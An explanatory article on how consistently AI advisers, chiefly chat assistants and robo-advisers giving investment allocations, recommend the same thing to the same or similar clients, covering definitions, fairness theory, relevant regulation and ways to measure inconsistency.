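# Consistency in AI advice: similar clients, repeated sessions and contradictory recommendations

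## What does consistency require of an AI adviser?

An AI adviser is a software system that recommends a course of action to a particular person, such as how much of their savings to hold in stocks or whether to see a doctor about a symptom. It is consistent when its recommendation depends on the relevant facts about that person, and not on chance, phrasing, the day of asking or irrelevant traits. Most of the direct evidence concerns investment advice, where recommendations are easy to compare because they often come down to one number, the percentage of savings to put in stocks.

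### Robo-advisers, chat assistants and hybrids

The robo-adviser is the older form of automated investment advice. According to the *Investor Bulletin* of the SEC, the American securities regulator, a robo-adviser uses an online questionnaire to collect a client's goals, investment horizon, income, other assets and risk tolerance, then creates and manages a portfolio based on the answers. *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* (Feng, Li and Liu, 2025) describes how the system typically sorts the client into a category such as "conservative", "moderate" or "aggressive", computes a mix of assets with a standard method for balancing risk against return, and rebalances the portfolio as markets move.

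General chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude have no fixed questionnaire, so clients type whatever seems relevant. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) cites industry surveys in which around half of American and British adults report using these tools for financial guidance, and OpenAI says more than 200 million people a month ask ChatGPT about money. The paper points out that nobody optimised these models to improve household finances. It is also hard to separate chatting from advising. When Anthropic let subscribers connect their bank accounts to Claude, it said it had not designed the tool to give investment advice, but Engadget's *Now Claude can help with your finances too* described the purpose as "personalized financial advice".

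Hybrid systems use a language model to interview the client and explain the result, and a conventional optimiser to compute the allocation. Feng and colleagues expect rigour and consistency from the optimiser and better communication from the language model. But the advice can still vary. If the language model classifies the same client as "moderate" on Monday and "cautious" on Thursday, the optimiser will produce two different portfolios.

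### Why one prompt can yield several answers

A language model writes its answer one token (a word, part of a word or a number) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The model then computes the next set of probabilities from the text including that token, so one early draw can affect the rest of the answer. For example, an answer that happens to open with the client's fear of losses will probably recommend a lower stock share than one that opens with the two decades left until retirement.

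Suppose this process, for a given prompt, recommends 60% stocks seven times in ten, 50% twice and 70% once. Someone who sends the prompt twice gets the same figure both times with probability 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54. The two answers differ nearly half the time, and the average gap is 5 percentage points, counting matches as zero. These numbers are invented and a little pessimistic. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts twice to seven current models and found average gaps of 0.6 to 4.2 points. Sampling is only one source of variation, but it alone shows that a chat assistant, unlike a calculator, has no single answer to a question.

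### Where the requirement was set out

In September 2025, Feng and colleagues proposed five principles for AI financial planning: fiduciary duty (acting in the client's interest), adaptive personalisation, technical robustness, fairness, and auditability. They divide robustness into resilience, accuracy and consistency. Resilience means that the system keeps working through market shocks and data outages, and accuracy means that its predictions stay reliable as conditions change. Consistency means that it should avoid "producing contradictory advice across similar profiles or changing outputs unpredictably between sessions". They name standardised decision rules and memory as ways to achieve this.

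The paper presents no experiment to support its claim that rules and memory make advice more consistent. It consists of case studies, a normative framework and a classification of systems into five levels of maturity. Its appendix grades each level for consistency (chatbots have "variable outputs", robo-advisers are consistent but degrade under stress) but gives no measurements to support the grades. By the paper's own account, no current product fully fits the lowest level at which a system corrects itself and stays logically consistent. An automated procedure is apparently not enough by itself to make advice consistent, since the paper also cites research in which robo-advisers gave similar clients different recommendations, depending on how the provider specified the model, how often it updated the data and how it weighted small differences in questionnaire answers.

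The requirement also needs sharper terms before anyone can test it. "Similar", "contradictory" and "unpredictably" each leave a good deal open.

### Four requirements

It helps to write the advice *a* as a function of everything that can influence it:

*a* = *f*(*s*, *z*, *w*, *h*, *m*, *ε*)

Here *s* stands for the material facts, which are the facts about the client or the world that ought to change the advice, and *z* stands for all other facts about the client. The wording of the request is *w*, the earlier conversations that the system can access are *h*, the model version is *m*, and the outcome of the random draws is *ε*. Each requirement fixes some of these arguments and lets others vary.

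| Requirement | Stays fixed | Varies | The advice should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat consistency | *s*, *z*, *w*, *h*, *m* | *ε* | stay the same |
| Session consistency | *s*, for one client | *w*, *h*, *m*, *ε* | stay the same |
| Cross-client consistency | *s*, across two clients | *z*, and usually *w*, *h* and *ε* | be alike |
| Responsiveness | everything except *s* | *s* | change by a fitting amount |

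A 45-year-old client with moderate risk tolerance and a 20-year investment horizon asks how much of her savings should be in stocks.

She sends her question to a chat assistant and gets 60%. She opens a new conversation, pastes in the same text, and gets 50%. Only *ε* has changed, so the assistant has violated repeat consistency.

Three months later her finances and plans are the same, but she words the question more anxiously ("I don't want to do anything silly with my retirement money") and the provider has released a new model. The answer is now 45%. This violates session consistency, whether the wording or the new model caused the change.

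Her neighbour is also 45, with the same income, savings, moderate risk tolerance and 20-year horizon. He mentions that he supports a different football club, and the adviser recommends 70%. The football club belongs to *z*, so the gap between their recommendations violates cross-client consistency, at least if it persists when both of them ask repeatedly.

Then she decides to buy a house in three years with most of the money. The assistant still recommends 60%, when its advice should have changed. Feng and colleagues use a similar case: a good planner would cut the portfolio's risk while the household saves for its down payment, and restore the old mix afterwards. They also warn of rigid robo-advisers that leave a client in the "aggressive" category for years while her income falls and she takes on more dependants. An assistant can also overreact. If her horizon shrinks from 20 years to 19,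 it is sensible to lower the recommended share, but a 25-point drop is far too large.

These requirements overlap. An adviser that gives different answers to the same prompt is also inconsistent between sessions, because a new session may use the same words, the same model and no history. But an adviser can be inconsistent between sessions even if it always gives the same answer to the same prompt, since its answer could still change by 20 points when the client rewords the question.

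Session consistency allows a client's history to affect a recommendation only as a source of material facts. If the client mentioned a generous pension in March and the assistant has no access to that conversation in June, a different recommendation in June may be a reasonable response to the information available. Clients' reports about themselves require similar caution. If a client ticks "moderate" in March and "cautious" in June, her attitude to risk may have changed, or she may have answered differently even though her attitude is the same.

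Experimenters isolate the effect of one input by holding the others fixed. Bakshi and colleagues built profiles of 800 real American households and submitted each in two versions that differed in one answer, the household's stated willingness to take financial risk. For the first 200 households, they also sent each prompt twice, so that only the random draws could differ between the repeats. Without that control, part of any difference between the two versions could be sampling noise.

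### How alike is alike?

Two real clients almost never share all their material facts. One may be 45 and the other 47, and one may have slightly more in the bank. Consistency across clients therefore needs a rule for near matches. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) proposed such a rule for systems that classify people, such as an advertising network that sorted website visitors into 66 groups so that a bank could choose which credit card to show them. The rule, now known as individual fairness, is that a system should treat similar people similarly.

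Formally, let *M*(*x*) be the probability distribution over outcomes that the system assigns to person *x*. Let *d*(*x*, *y*) measure how different two people are for the task at hand, and let *D* measure how different two distributions are. The condition, for every pair of people, is

*D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*)

One choice for *D* is the statistical distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each outcome's two probabilities. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common.

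For advice that takes the form of a number, a simpler version is often enough. If *A*(*x*) is the average stock share that the adviser recommends to client *x* over many draws, then

|*A*(*x*) − *A*(*y*)| ≤ *L* · *d*(*x*, *y*)

A simpler version of the condition requires the difference between two clients' average advice to be at most a constant *L* times the material difference between the clients. If advice is given on a scale from 0 to 100% stocks, the original condition with statistical distance implies this version with *L* = 100 percentage points. The simpler version is weaker because it compares only averages. Suppose an adviser always recommends 50% stocks to one client, and recommends either 0% or 100% to another on the toss of a fair coin. The adviser satisfies the simpler version however similar the two clients are, because both clients' recommendations average 50%.

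For example, *d* could count each year's difference in age or horizon as 0.01, each step's difference in risk tolerance as 0.15, and differences in gender and football club as zero. With *L* = 100, the average advice to our 45-year-old may then differ by at most 3 points from the average advice to an otherwise identical 48-year-old, and by at most 15 points from the average advice to an otherwise identical client who is one step more cautious. It must be the same as the average advice to her neighbour.

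Choosing those weights is an ethical decision that the inequality cannot settle. If gender has a weight of 0.05 instead of zero, an adviser may recommend 5 percentage points less in stocks to every woman than to an otherwise identical man and still satisfy the condition. Choukhmane and colleagues added labels such as "I am a man" to otherwise identical prompts, and the model recommended higher stock shares to the men. One can call that discrimination, but Feng and colleagues cite Ellevest, an investment platform that openly tailors portfolios to women's longer lives and career interruptions, as an example of *inclusive* design. If a client states a 20-year horizon, that arguably already accounts for longevity, so the weight for gender should be zero, though someone who thinks that clients misjudge their own horizons might disagree.

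Dwork and colleagues call justifying the metric one of the most challenging aspects of their framework. They envisage a metric that is public and open to revision, either imposed by a regulator or proposed by a civil rights organisation. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) also lists the need for policymakers to define a distance metric among the practical drawbacks. Existing law offers a starting point for investment advice. Regulators require the advice to follow from the client's goals, circumstances and willingness to take risk, which identifies the material facts but not how much weight each should have.

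Even a simple formula for similarity involves choices. In a hiring example, *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) divides the difference in two applicants' experience by the largest such difference in the dataset. Adding one applicant with far more experience than the rest, say forty years, shrinks the measured differences between all the others, so the condition becomes stricter for them even though their own experience has not changed.

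*Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) calls it too permissive to treat two clients as similar whenever they match on everything except sensitive facts, because the remaining facts can stand in for the sensitive ones, as postcodes do for ethnicity. Free text makes the problem worse. In the experiment by Choukhmane and colleagues, about two-thirds of the gender gap in recommended holdings of diversified stock funds came from differences in what men and women wrote, and persisted when both carried the same gender label. Some of those differences may be material facts, which can justify different advice, but differences in phrasing alone should have no effect.

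The condition also falls short of the four requirements in two ways. First, it limits how much advice can differ between clients but doesn't require it to differ at all. Dwork and colleagues note that a system can always satisfy the condition by giving everyone the same distribution, so an adviser that tells every client "60%" would pass with no responsiveness. Human advisers can come close to this too. Feng and colleagues cite a study of Canadian households in which the adviser's characteristics explained more of the variation in portfolios than the client's risk tolerance, age or horizon did. Dwork and colleagues address the problem by minimising a separate measure of loss subject to the condition, which rewards telling people apart.

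The condition constrains the distribution of advice, but each client receives only one draw from it. The earlier prompt yields 60%, 50% or 70% with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Giving two identical clients those same odds satisfies the condition exactly, since the distance between their distributions is zero, yet they receive different advice 46% of the time. That may be acceptable for choosing an advertisement, but advice on retirement savings must also meet a separate requirement of repeat consistency.

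### Consistent advice can be wrong

Suppose any stock share from 55% to 65% would be defensible for the 45-year-old, and she asks each of four advisers the same question three times.

| | Every answer defensible | At least one answer indefensible |
|---|---|---|
| **Consistent** | 60%, 60%, 60% | 20%, 20%, 20% |
| **Inconsistent** | 55%, 60%, 65% | 20%, 60%, 95% |

The adviser that always answers 20% passes any test of repetition, while the one that answers 55%, 60% and 65% fails a strict test even though none of its answers is bad. Such a failure is possible only because the question has more than one acceptable answer. When a question has only one, two different answers prove that at least one is wrong, even if we don't know which. This makes consistency tests attractive in practice, and Bakshi and colleagues stress that theirs can be run without a view on what the right advice is.

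A good consistency result is weak evidence that the advice is good. In one of their experiments, Bakshi and colleagues described 100 households to each model as completely unwilling to take financial risk. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended 0% stocks to all 100, whatever their age, wealth or investment horizon. This uniform recommendation may still be poor advice for a young household with thirty years to invest.

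## Why want consistent advice, and what speaks against it?

Consistent advice can be wrong, so why want consistency as well as good advice? The usual reasons, some better than others, concern the client who must act on an answer, the neighbour who got a different one, and the firm that has to justify both.

### Which answer should the client act on?

The 45-year-old from the earlier example asked twice and got 60% stocks, then 50%. She can't tell which figure is better, which is why she needs an adviser. She may pick the one that suits her mood, or keep asking until the assistant gives the number she had in mind.

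Holding 60% stocks and holding 50% are meaningfully different plans. If stocks returned a steady 7% a year and bonds 3%, $100,000 would grow over 20 years to about $286,000 at 60% stocks and $265,000 at 50%. This doesn't show that 60% is the better advice, because real returns fluctuate and holding more stocks also means larger possible losses.

Most clients ask only once, though, and never face this dilemma. They also get no warning that another answer was possible. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) tested how people react when they can see the variation. They recruited 19 people at their university, nearly all students, and gave each participant one of four questions: who invented the lightbulb, a riddle about siblings, whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn, or how a senior engineer can best keep a healthy work-life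 balance. Every participant read a single GPT-4 answer, a set of ten answers, and another set of ten in which colours marked similar passages. For each set of ten, participants were asked to imagine that they had asked the same question on ten separate occasions.

Seeing ten answers instead of one made no statistically significant difference to questionnaire scores for trust, workload or how human the system seemed. With 19 participants, this is weak evidence of no effect, and the interviews are more informative. One participant who saw the riddle answers contradict each other concluded, "okay, it has no idea what it's talking about", and admitted being more inclined to trust a single answer. Another, who had the Jupiter question, "wouldn't even check Google" if the main answer stayed the same. Both treated agreement as a sign of accuracy, but the researchers warn that a model may give the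 wrong answer more often than the right one.

Only four participants had the question about work-life balance. The ten answers they received agreed on setting boundaries but differed on whether to keep strict or flexible hours and whether to put exercise or personal interests first. One participant complained of conflicting advice. Another trusted the system more because several answers would always include something to approve of. Swoopes and colleagues suggest that people may welcome disagreement on subjective matters. This is plausible, but four people's reactions to a question with no money at stake can't show that it holds for retirement savings. It is also a little worrying that a client might trust an adviser for letting her choose the answer she already liked.

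### Should similar clients get similar advice?

The neighbour with the same finances got 70%. Whether the 45-year-old has a complaint depends on where the gap comes from.

If the adviser recommends less in stocks to women in general, she has a complaint even if both figures are defensible, because the system treats her differently for a reason unrelated to her finances. If the gap comes from the random draw, her complaint is harder to state, because both neighbours had the same chance of each answer before they asked. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that a single decision-maker does not wrong someone merely by deciding arbitrarily. Their main examples are decisions about jobs and loans, and they think the moral problem arises when the same arbitrary rule repeatedly shuts out the same people.

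A lottery can be a fair way to hand out something scarce, such as places at a popular school, but good advice doesn't need to be rationed, because giving it to the neighbour takes nothing from her. Still, if she draws an indefensible 20%, her best complaint is that the advice is bad, and she can make it without mentioning the neighbour. Fairness is therefore a strong reason to remove *systematic* differences between similar clients, but a weaker reason to remove random ones, which matter mainly because some of the resulting advice does harm.

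### Can a firm justify advice that changes?

A firm that recommends holding 60% in stocks should be able to explain why 60% suits this client. Suppose its system recommends 60% and cites her long investment horizon, then on a second run recommends 45% and cites her fear of losses. Since the facts were the same both times, neither reason fully explains the recommendation.

This doesn't prove that either recommendation is unsuitable. Suitability usually allows a range, and an adviser whose recommendations vary between 55% and 65% may never leave it. The firm needs to show that the answers stay inside the range, and one good answer is weak evidence of that. If a share *p* of all answers to a prompt falls outside the range, the chance that *n* test runs all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 1%, this chance drops below 5% only at 299 runs. A firm would need about 300 passing runs, on a single client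 profile with a single wording, to be reasonably confident that fewer than 1% of the answers are unsuitable.

The firm could instead check each recommendation against a permitted range before the client sees it. That would show that every recommendation is suitable without making them identical. The need to justify advice is therefore a stronger reason to limit how much the advice varies than to eliminate the variation.

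### A firm answers for its chatbot

The standard example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page on the same website with the opposite policy, that passengers could not apply after travelling. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied for the reduced fare within a week. The airline admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but they could not agree on a refund.

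Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, including a chatbot. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

That reasoning undercuts one excuse for inconsistent advice, that a careful client can always ask again. But as Business Law Today notes, the decision came from a tribunal, not a court. The legal ground was also narrow. Moffatt had to show that the statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading, that the airline had been negligent in making it, and that relying on it was reasonable and caused a loss. The airline had only one policy, so one of the two statements had to be false. An adviser that recommends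 55% on Monday and 60% on Thursday may have made no false statement. The decision supports a duty to be accurate more than a duty to be consistent, although a client with two contradictory transcripts would have some evidence to show a tribunal.

### How consistent are human advisers?

The best-known measurement, which comes from insurance, suggests that human professionals are not very consistent. *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, describes an audit at an insurance company. Its executives wrote realistic cases, and its underwriters, the employees who set premiums, priced the same cases independently. For each pair of underwriters, the researchers divided the difference between the two premiums by their average. The median result was 55%, equivalent to one underwriter setting a premium of $9,500 and another $16,700. Most of the executives had expected about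 10%.

The largest average gap that Bakshi and colleagues found between repeats is small by comparison: 4.2 points, or about 7% of a recommendation near 60%. But this comparison favors the models, because the audit compared different people, while the repeated prompts compared one model with itself. A closer human counterpart would be one underwriter who prices the same file twice without remembering the first time. Setting a premium is also a different task from recommending how much to hold in stocks.

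The Canadian study of human investment advisers mentioned earlier, by Stephen Foerster and co-authors (2017), found that portfolios depended more on the adviser than on the client. Advice was therefore inconsistent between advisers, and similar clients could hold quite different portfolios. Each adviser also responded little to differences between clients, giving much the same portfolio to people who could be very different. Feng and colleagues add that advised portfolios carried average expenses of about 2.5% a year, roughly 1.5 percentage points more than comparable lifecycle funds, which adjust the mix of assets as the investor ages.

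An AI adviser could therefore be somewhat inconsistent and still be an improvement. But Feng and colleagues point out that human advisers are licensed and professionally liable, so a client who receives unsuitable advice knows whom to pursue.

### What regulators require

A firm's duty to check the information that goes into its advice is easy to confuse with its duty to test whether the advice is stable. A client might tick "high risk tolerance" but also mention that she will need the money in two years. The first duty requires the firm to notice the tension and ask her about it. To meet the second, the firm would submit her settled profile many times, in different words, and compare the recommendations. Even if the firm checks her information flawlessly, it can still recommend an allocation of 60% in one session and 45% in the next.

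American rules for investment advice mostly concern the first duty. Under the SEC's Regulation Best Interest, which has applied since 2020, a broker must have a reasonable basis for believing that a recommendation is in the particular customer's best interest, given their finances, goals, time horizon and risk tolerance. The suitability rule of FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, is similar and covers recommendations outside that regulation. Registered investment advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty, which includes giving advice in the client's best interest. None of these rules expressly requires a firm to test whether its system gives consistent answers when asked the same question twice.

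Regulation Best Interest covers advice over time in one respect. A series of recommended trades must not be excessive when taken together, even if each one looks fine on its own. An adviser that moved a client from 60% stocks to 45% and back every few weeks could break this rule even if every portfolio it recommended was defensible.

European rules come closer to the second duty. ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, issued suitability guidelines in 2023 under which firms should take reasonable steps to make sure that client information is reliable, and should not lean too heavily on clients' assessments of themselves. For automated tools, ESMA also expects firms to document the design of their algorithms, to control changes to them, and to monitor and test them regularly so that suitability assessments remain consistent. It doesn't prescribe repeated prompts or set a limit on how far answers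 may vary, and its references to decision trees and decision rules fit a conventional robo-adviser better than a chat assistant. (Britain's targeted support regime, under which firms make one suggestion to a whole group of similar consumers, takes yet another approach.)

These duties fall on brokers, investment firms and registered advisers. The provider of a general chat assistant may well argue that it is none of these, as Anthropic's statement that its tool is not designed for investment advice suggests.

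According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". The words "in those respects" tie consistency to these three properties. A system that gives bad advice to 5% of clients every month has a steady level of accuracy, even if it is a different 5% each month. The robustness requirement might cover more, since the Commission's summary refers to resilience against "errors, inconsistencies and faults", but the summary is not legally binding.

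Article 15 also doesn't seem to cover investment advice as such. It applies to high-risk systems, and Annex III of the Act lists the stand-alone uses that count as high-risk. In finance, these are assessing people's creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance; recommending a portfolio is not listed. A general assistant might still come under the high-risk rules because of its other uses. Under draft Commission guidance described in Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, providers of multi-purpose systems should consistently exclude high-risk uses in their documentation, marketing and contracts to stay outside those rules.

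Even for the listed uses, the duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems under Annex I, which covers products such as medical devices and machinery, they start on 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* page.

American bank regulators have long dealt with a related problem called model risk, the harm that can follow when a bank relies on a model's output. Three federal agencies revised their guidance on it in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, describes validating models before first use, comparing their outputs with real outcomes, and continuing to monitor them. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI (systems that write text, and systems that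 take actions) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies still expect banks to determine suitable controls for such systems through their own risk management. The guidance is not enforceable, and the agencies consider it most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

In the hybrid advisers described earlier, the optimiser that computes the portfolio counts as a model under the guidance because it applies financial theory to produce a number. The guidance does not cover the language model that classifies the client as "moderate" or "cautious", although that step is the more likely source of inconsistent advice.

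Bank regulators have begun to address this. The OCC, which supervises national banks, announced in *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026) that the agencies would ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including generative AI. In November 2026 it issued a framework for its own examiners. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC recognises in the framework that validating a system once may not be enough when its outputs are nondeterministic, or when model updates, prompts or outside suppliers change its behaviour. Much the same sources of variation affect repeat and session consistency. But the framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it.

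### A consistent error reaches every client

One objection to consistency is that it spreads mistakes. Feng and colleagues observe that a biased human adviser might affect a handful of clients, while a biased algorithm might affect thousands at once. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, describe the same problem for banks whose employees build AI agents on a shared platform. A fault in the platform, such as overly broad access rights, would appear in every agent built on it.

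Suppose two advisers each have 1,000 similar clients. The first draws each client's advice independently, with a 10% chance of a bad recommendation. The second draws once, with the same 10% chance, and gives every client the result. On average, each adviser harms 100 clients, but the first nearly always harms between 80 and 120, while the second harms either nobody or all 1,000. An individual client faces the same risk with either adviser, but the firm or regulator has to worry about the case where every client is harmed at once.

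If the provider in this example stores its system's first recommendation, the advice becomes stable, but the chance that it is bad stays at 10%. Consistency reduces error only if the provider chooses the stored answer by a better method than a single draw.

When the same error affects many clients, a firm can at least find and correct all the cases together. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the OCC's framework suggests that after an AI system goes wrong, a bank may identify everyone affected, assess the harm to each and verify that it has put things right. The bank can look up every client to whom a fixed rule applied if that rule caused the error, but it must review the recommendations one by one if the errors were random.

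But somebody has to notice the error first, and a test of consistency won't reveal it.

### Does consistency remove second chances?

Creel and Hellman's worry about repeated exclusion leads to a different objection. If every employer screens applicants with the same algorithm, a person it wrongly rejects is shut out by all of them. If employers used different screening methods, one of them might accept her. Creel and Hellman suggest adding some randomness to such systems, so that the same people aren't rejected everywhere.

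Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan show in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of decisions even if it is more accurate than the methods it replaces. In their model, two firms hire in turn from the same pool, and each can rank the candidates itself or use a common algorithm that ranks them more accurately. If both use the algorithm, the second firm takes the best remaining candidate on the same list. If each forms its own judgement, the second firm may spot a strong candidate whom the first overlooked. For some levels of accuracy, the two firms together hire better people by relying on their own judgement, even though each firm individually would do better to use the algorithm.

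Clients who ask for advice are not competing for one portfolio, so this result doesn't directly apply to them. But they can lose an independent second opinion. If each of three advisers has a 10% chance of overlooking the significance of a client's pension, and their mistakes are independent, all three will overlook it in one case in a thousand, compared with one in ten if they all run on the same model and make the same mistakes.

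But repeat consistency only requires each adviser to agree with itself, so different firms can still use different models and methods and reach different recommendations. Random variation within one model is also a poor substitute for that variety, because all the answers come from the same training and may share the same blind spot.

Randomness also helps clients seeking advice much less than it helps job applicants. A rejected applicant who gets a second chance from a randomised system knows it has worked when she gets the job. But a client who is advised 20% and then 60% can't tell from the figures alone which recommendation is better.

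### When several answers are defensible

The last objection is that variety in advice is informative. If any stock share from 55% to 65% would suit the client, an adviser that always recommends 60% hides that range from her. Swoopes and colleagues similarly conclude from their interviews that an interface that presents a range of suggestions may serve people seeking advice better than a single definitive answer.

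How much this helps depends on the question. The suggestions about work-life balance were largely compatible, since a person can keep strict hours and also take up running. A client can't hold both 55% and 65% of the same savings in stocks, though. If she sees both numbers, she learns that the decision is less clear-cut than it would seem from one, but she still has to choose.

Varied answers also inform a client only if she sees more than one of them. If she asks once and is told 55%, and her neighbour asks once and is told 65%, neither learns that the other answer was possible. An adviser could give both of them the whole range every time they ask, explain which considerations favour the upper or lower end, and recommend 60% as a default. Its advice would then be consistent without hiding the alternatives.

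## How is inconsistency measured?

Testing an adviser for consistency means asking it the same question several times and comparing the answers. The main difficulties are deciding what counts as the same question and expressing the differences between answers as a number.

### Setting up the test

The tester first chooses a fixed set of client profiles. Some researchers, such as Bakshi and colleagues, use survey households, which have realistic combinations of age, income and wealth. Others generate profiles, which lets them cover rare cases such as a wealthy 25-year-old who needs the money in five years. Either way, the test needs many profiles, because an adviser may advise consistently when a client's needs are obvious but not when the client falls between two categories.

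The tester then decides what to hold constant. For repeat consistency, the tester keeps the prompt, model version, sampling settings and available tools the same. Hsu and colleagues use a similar list to identify an AI agent at a bank, but add the software around the model, its access rights, and where and when it runs. A tester could record the same details.

Some settings have no neutral value, such as temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, set temperature to zero where providers allowed this, to see how much variation remains without sampling. *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026) used the providers' defaults, which are closer to what clients get.

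The timing of repeated questions also matters. In that study, three models were asked about each of 1,000 profiles five times, once on 8 May 2026 and four times on 28 May. The model identifiers stayed the same, but Żatuchin (2026) warns in *The Dice Roll Method* that providers can change how they run a model without changing its version. He recommends comparing answers from separate periods before treating them as repeats of one another.

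Each repeat of a question needs a fresh session, because a model that can see its earlier answer may copy it. To test session consistency, the tester changes the wording, the history or the model version, preferably one at a time.

Last, the tester has to extract the recommendation from each reply. Bakshi and colleagues asked for a single percentage in a fixed format, and only four of their 77,014 replies were unreadable. *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* had the models choose between portfolios with 30%, 60% and 90% in stocks. This format is easy to score but hides small changes. For example, if an adviser's percentages vary around 60% with a standard deviation of 4 points and it picks the nearest portfolio, it will choose the 60% one practically every time and look perfectly consistent.

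Ordinary data errors can do more damage than any of this. Bakshi and colleagues had to set aside a run of 7,182 requests because a file stored answers on a 0–10 scale as 1–11, which made every client look slightly bolder than they were.

### Agreement between categories

Suppose ten sessions with the same client give seven recommendations of "balanced" and three of "conservative". Ten answers form 45 pairs. The seven "balanced" answers make 21 matching pairs and the three "conservative" ones make 3, so the pairwise agreement is 24/45, or 0.53. This is the chance that two of these sessions, picked at random, agree. In general, if *n* sessions give answer *j* a total of *n*ⱼ times,

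*A* = Σⱼ *n*ⱼ(*n*ⱼ − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)]

and the tester averages *A* over clients.

A simpler measure is the share of unanimous profiles, meaning clients who got the same answer every time. It suits cases where any change is a problem, but it depends on the number of repeats. If a client has a 70% chance of being told "balanced" and a 30% chance of being told "conservative" each time, the answers will all match 17% of the time with five repeats but only 3% with ten. The same adviser therefore looks less consistent in a longer test, a problem that pairwise agreement doesn't have.

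Both measures can flatter an adviser that says nearly the same thing to everyone. If it ignores the client and answers "balanced" nine times in ten at random, its pairwise agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Fleiss's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*Ā* − *A*ₑ) / (1 − *A*ₑ)

Here *Ā* is the average pairwise agreement, and *A*ₑ is the agreement expected if the adviser drew every answer at random from its overall mix of answers. *A*ₑ equals the sum of the squared shares of each answer in that mix. For the adviser who ignores the client, *Ā* and *A*ₑ are both 0.82, so kappa is zero.

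In *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor*, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the conservative portfolio 47.1% of the time, the balanced one 30.8% and the aggressive one 22.1%, which gives an *A*ₑ of about 0.366. Among its five answers per profile, 95.8% of pairs agreed. Kappa is therefore (0.958 − 0.366) / (1 − 0.366), or 0.93.

Kappa suits comparisons between advisers that use the categories in different proportions. It is undefined for an adviser that gives every client the same answer, because the formula becomes zero divided by zero. It also treats a switch from "conservative" to "aggressive" the same as a switch from "conservative" to "balanced", so for ordered categories a weighted kappa that penalises larger jumps more heavily is usually better.

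### Percentages

When advice is a number, exact agreement is too strict, because 60% and 61% are practically the same advice. The swing, which is the average absolute difference between two recommendations to the same client, keeps the original units:

swing = (1/*N*) Σᵢ |*a*ᵢ₁ − *a*ᵢ₂|

This is the measure to show a client or a regulator, who can judge directly whether 4 points matter. But an average swing of 4 points could mean that everyone's advice changes by 4 points, or that one client in ten sees a 40-point change and the rest see none. It helps to also report the share of clients whose advice changes by at least some threshold, as Bakshi and colleagues do for changes of 20 points or more.

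The intraclass correlation compares the noise with the differences between clients:

ICC = *σ*²_between / (*σ*²_between + *σ*²_within)

The between-client variance measures how much clients' average recommendations differ, and the within-client variance measures how much one client's recommendations vary across sessions. If the between-client variance is 400 and the within-client variance is 16, the intraclass correlation (ICC) is 400/416, or 0.96, so 96% of the variation in advice comes from differences between clients. Even with an ICC this high, the within-client standard deviation is 4 points, and two sessions with the same client differ by about 4.5 points on average (2 × 4/√π) if the errors are normally distributed.

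The ICC also depends on which clients the tester chose. With the same noise but a more uniform set of clients, whose between-client variance is only 25, the ICC falls to 25/41, or 0.61. An ICC from a test with very varied profiles therefore says little about consistency among clients who resemble each other. (A small correction is necessary in practice. Averages over five sessions still contain a fifth of the within-client variance, so the tester has to subtract that from the variance of the averages.)

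A similar measure is the swing divided by the spread, where the spread is the standard deviation of advice across clients. In the example, the spread is √416, or 20.4 points, and the ratio is 0.22. If the errors are normally distributed, the ratio equals 1.13 × √(1 − ICC), so each measure can be calculated from the other, but the noise is easier to notice in a ratio of 0.22 than in an ICC of 0.96.

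The ratio is most useful for judging a proposed remedy. Suppose a provider pulls every recommendation halfway towards 50% stocks. This halves the swing, from 4.5 points to about 2.3, but it also halves the spread, so the ratio stays at 0.22. Clients get more similar advice, but each client's advice is no steadier relative to the differences between clients.

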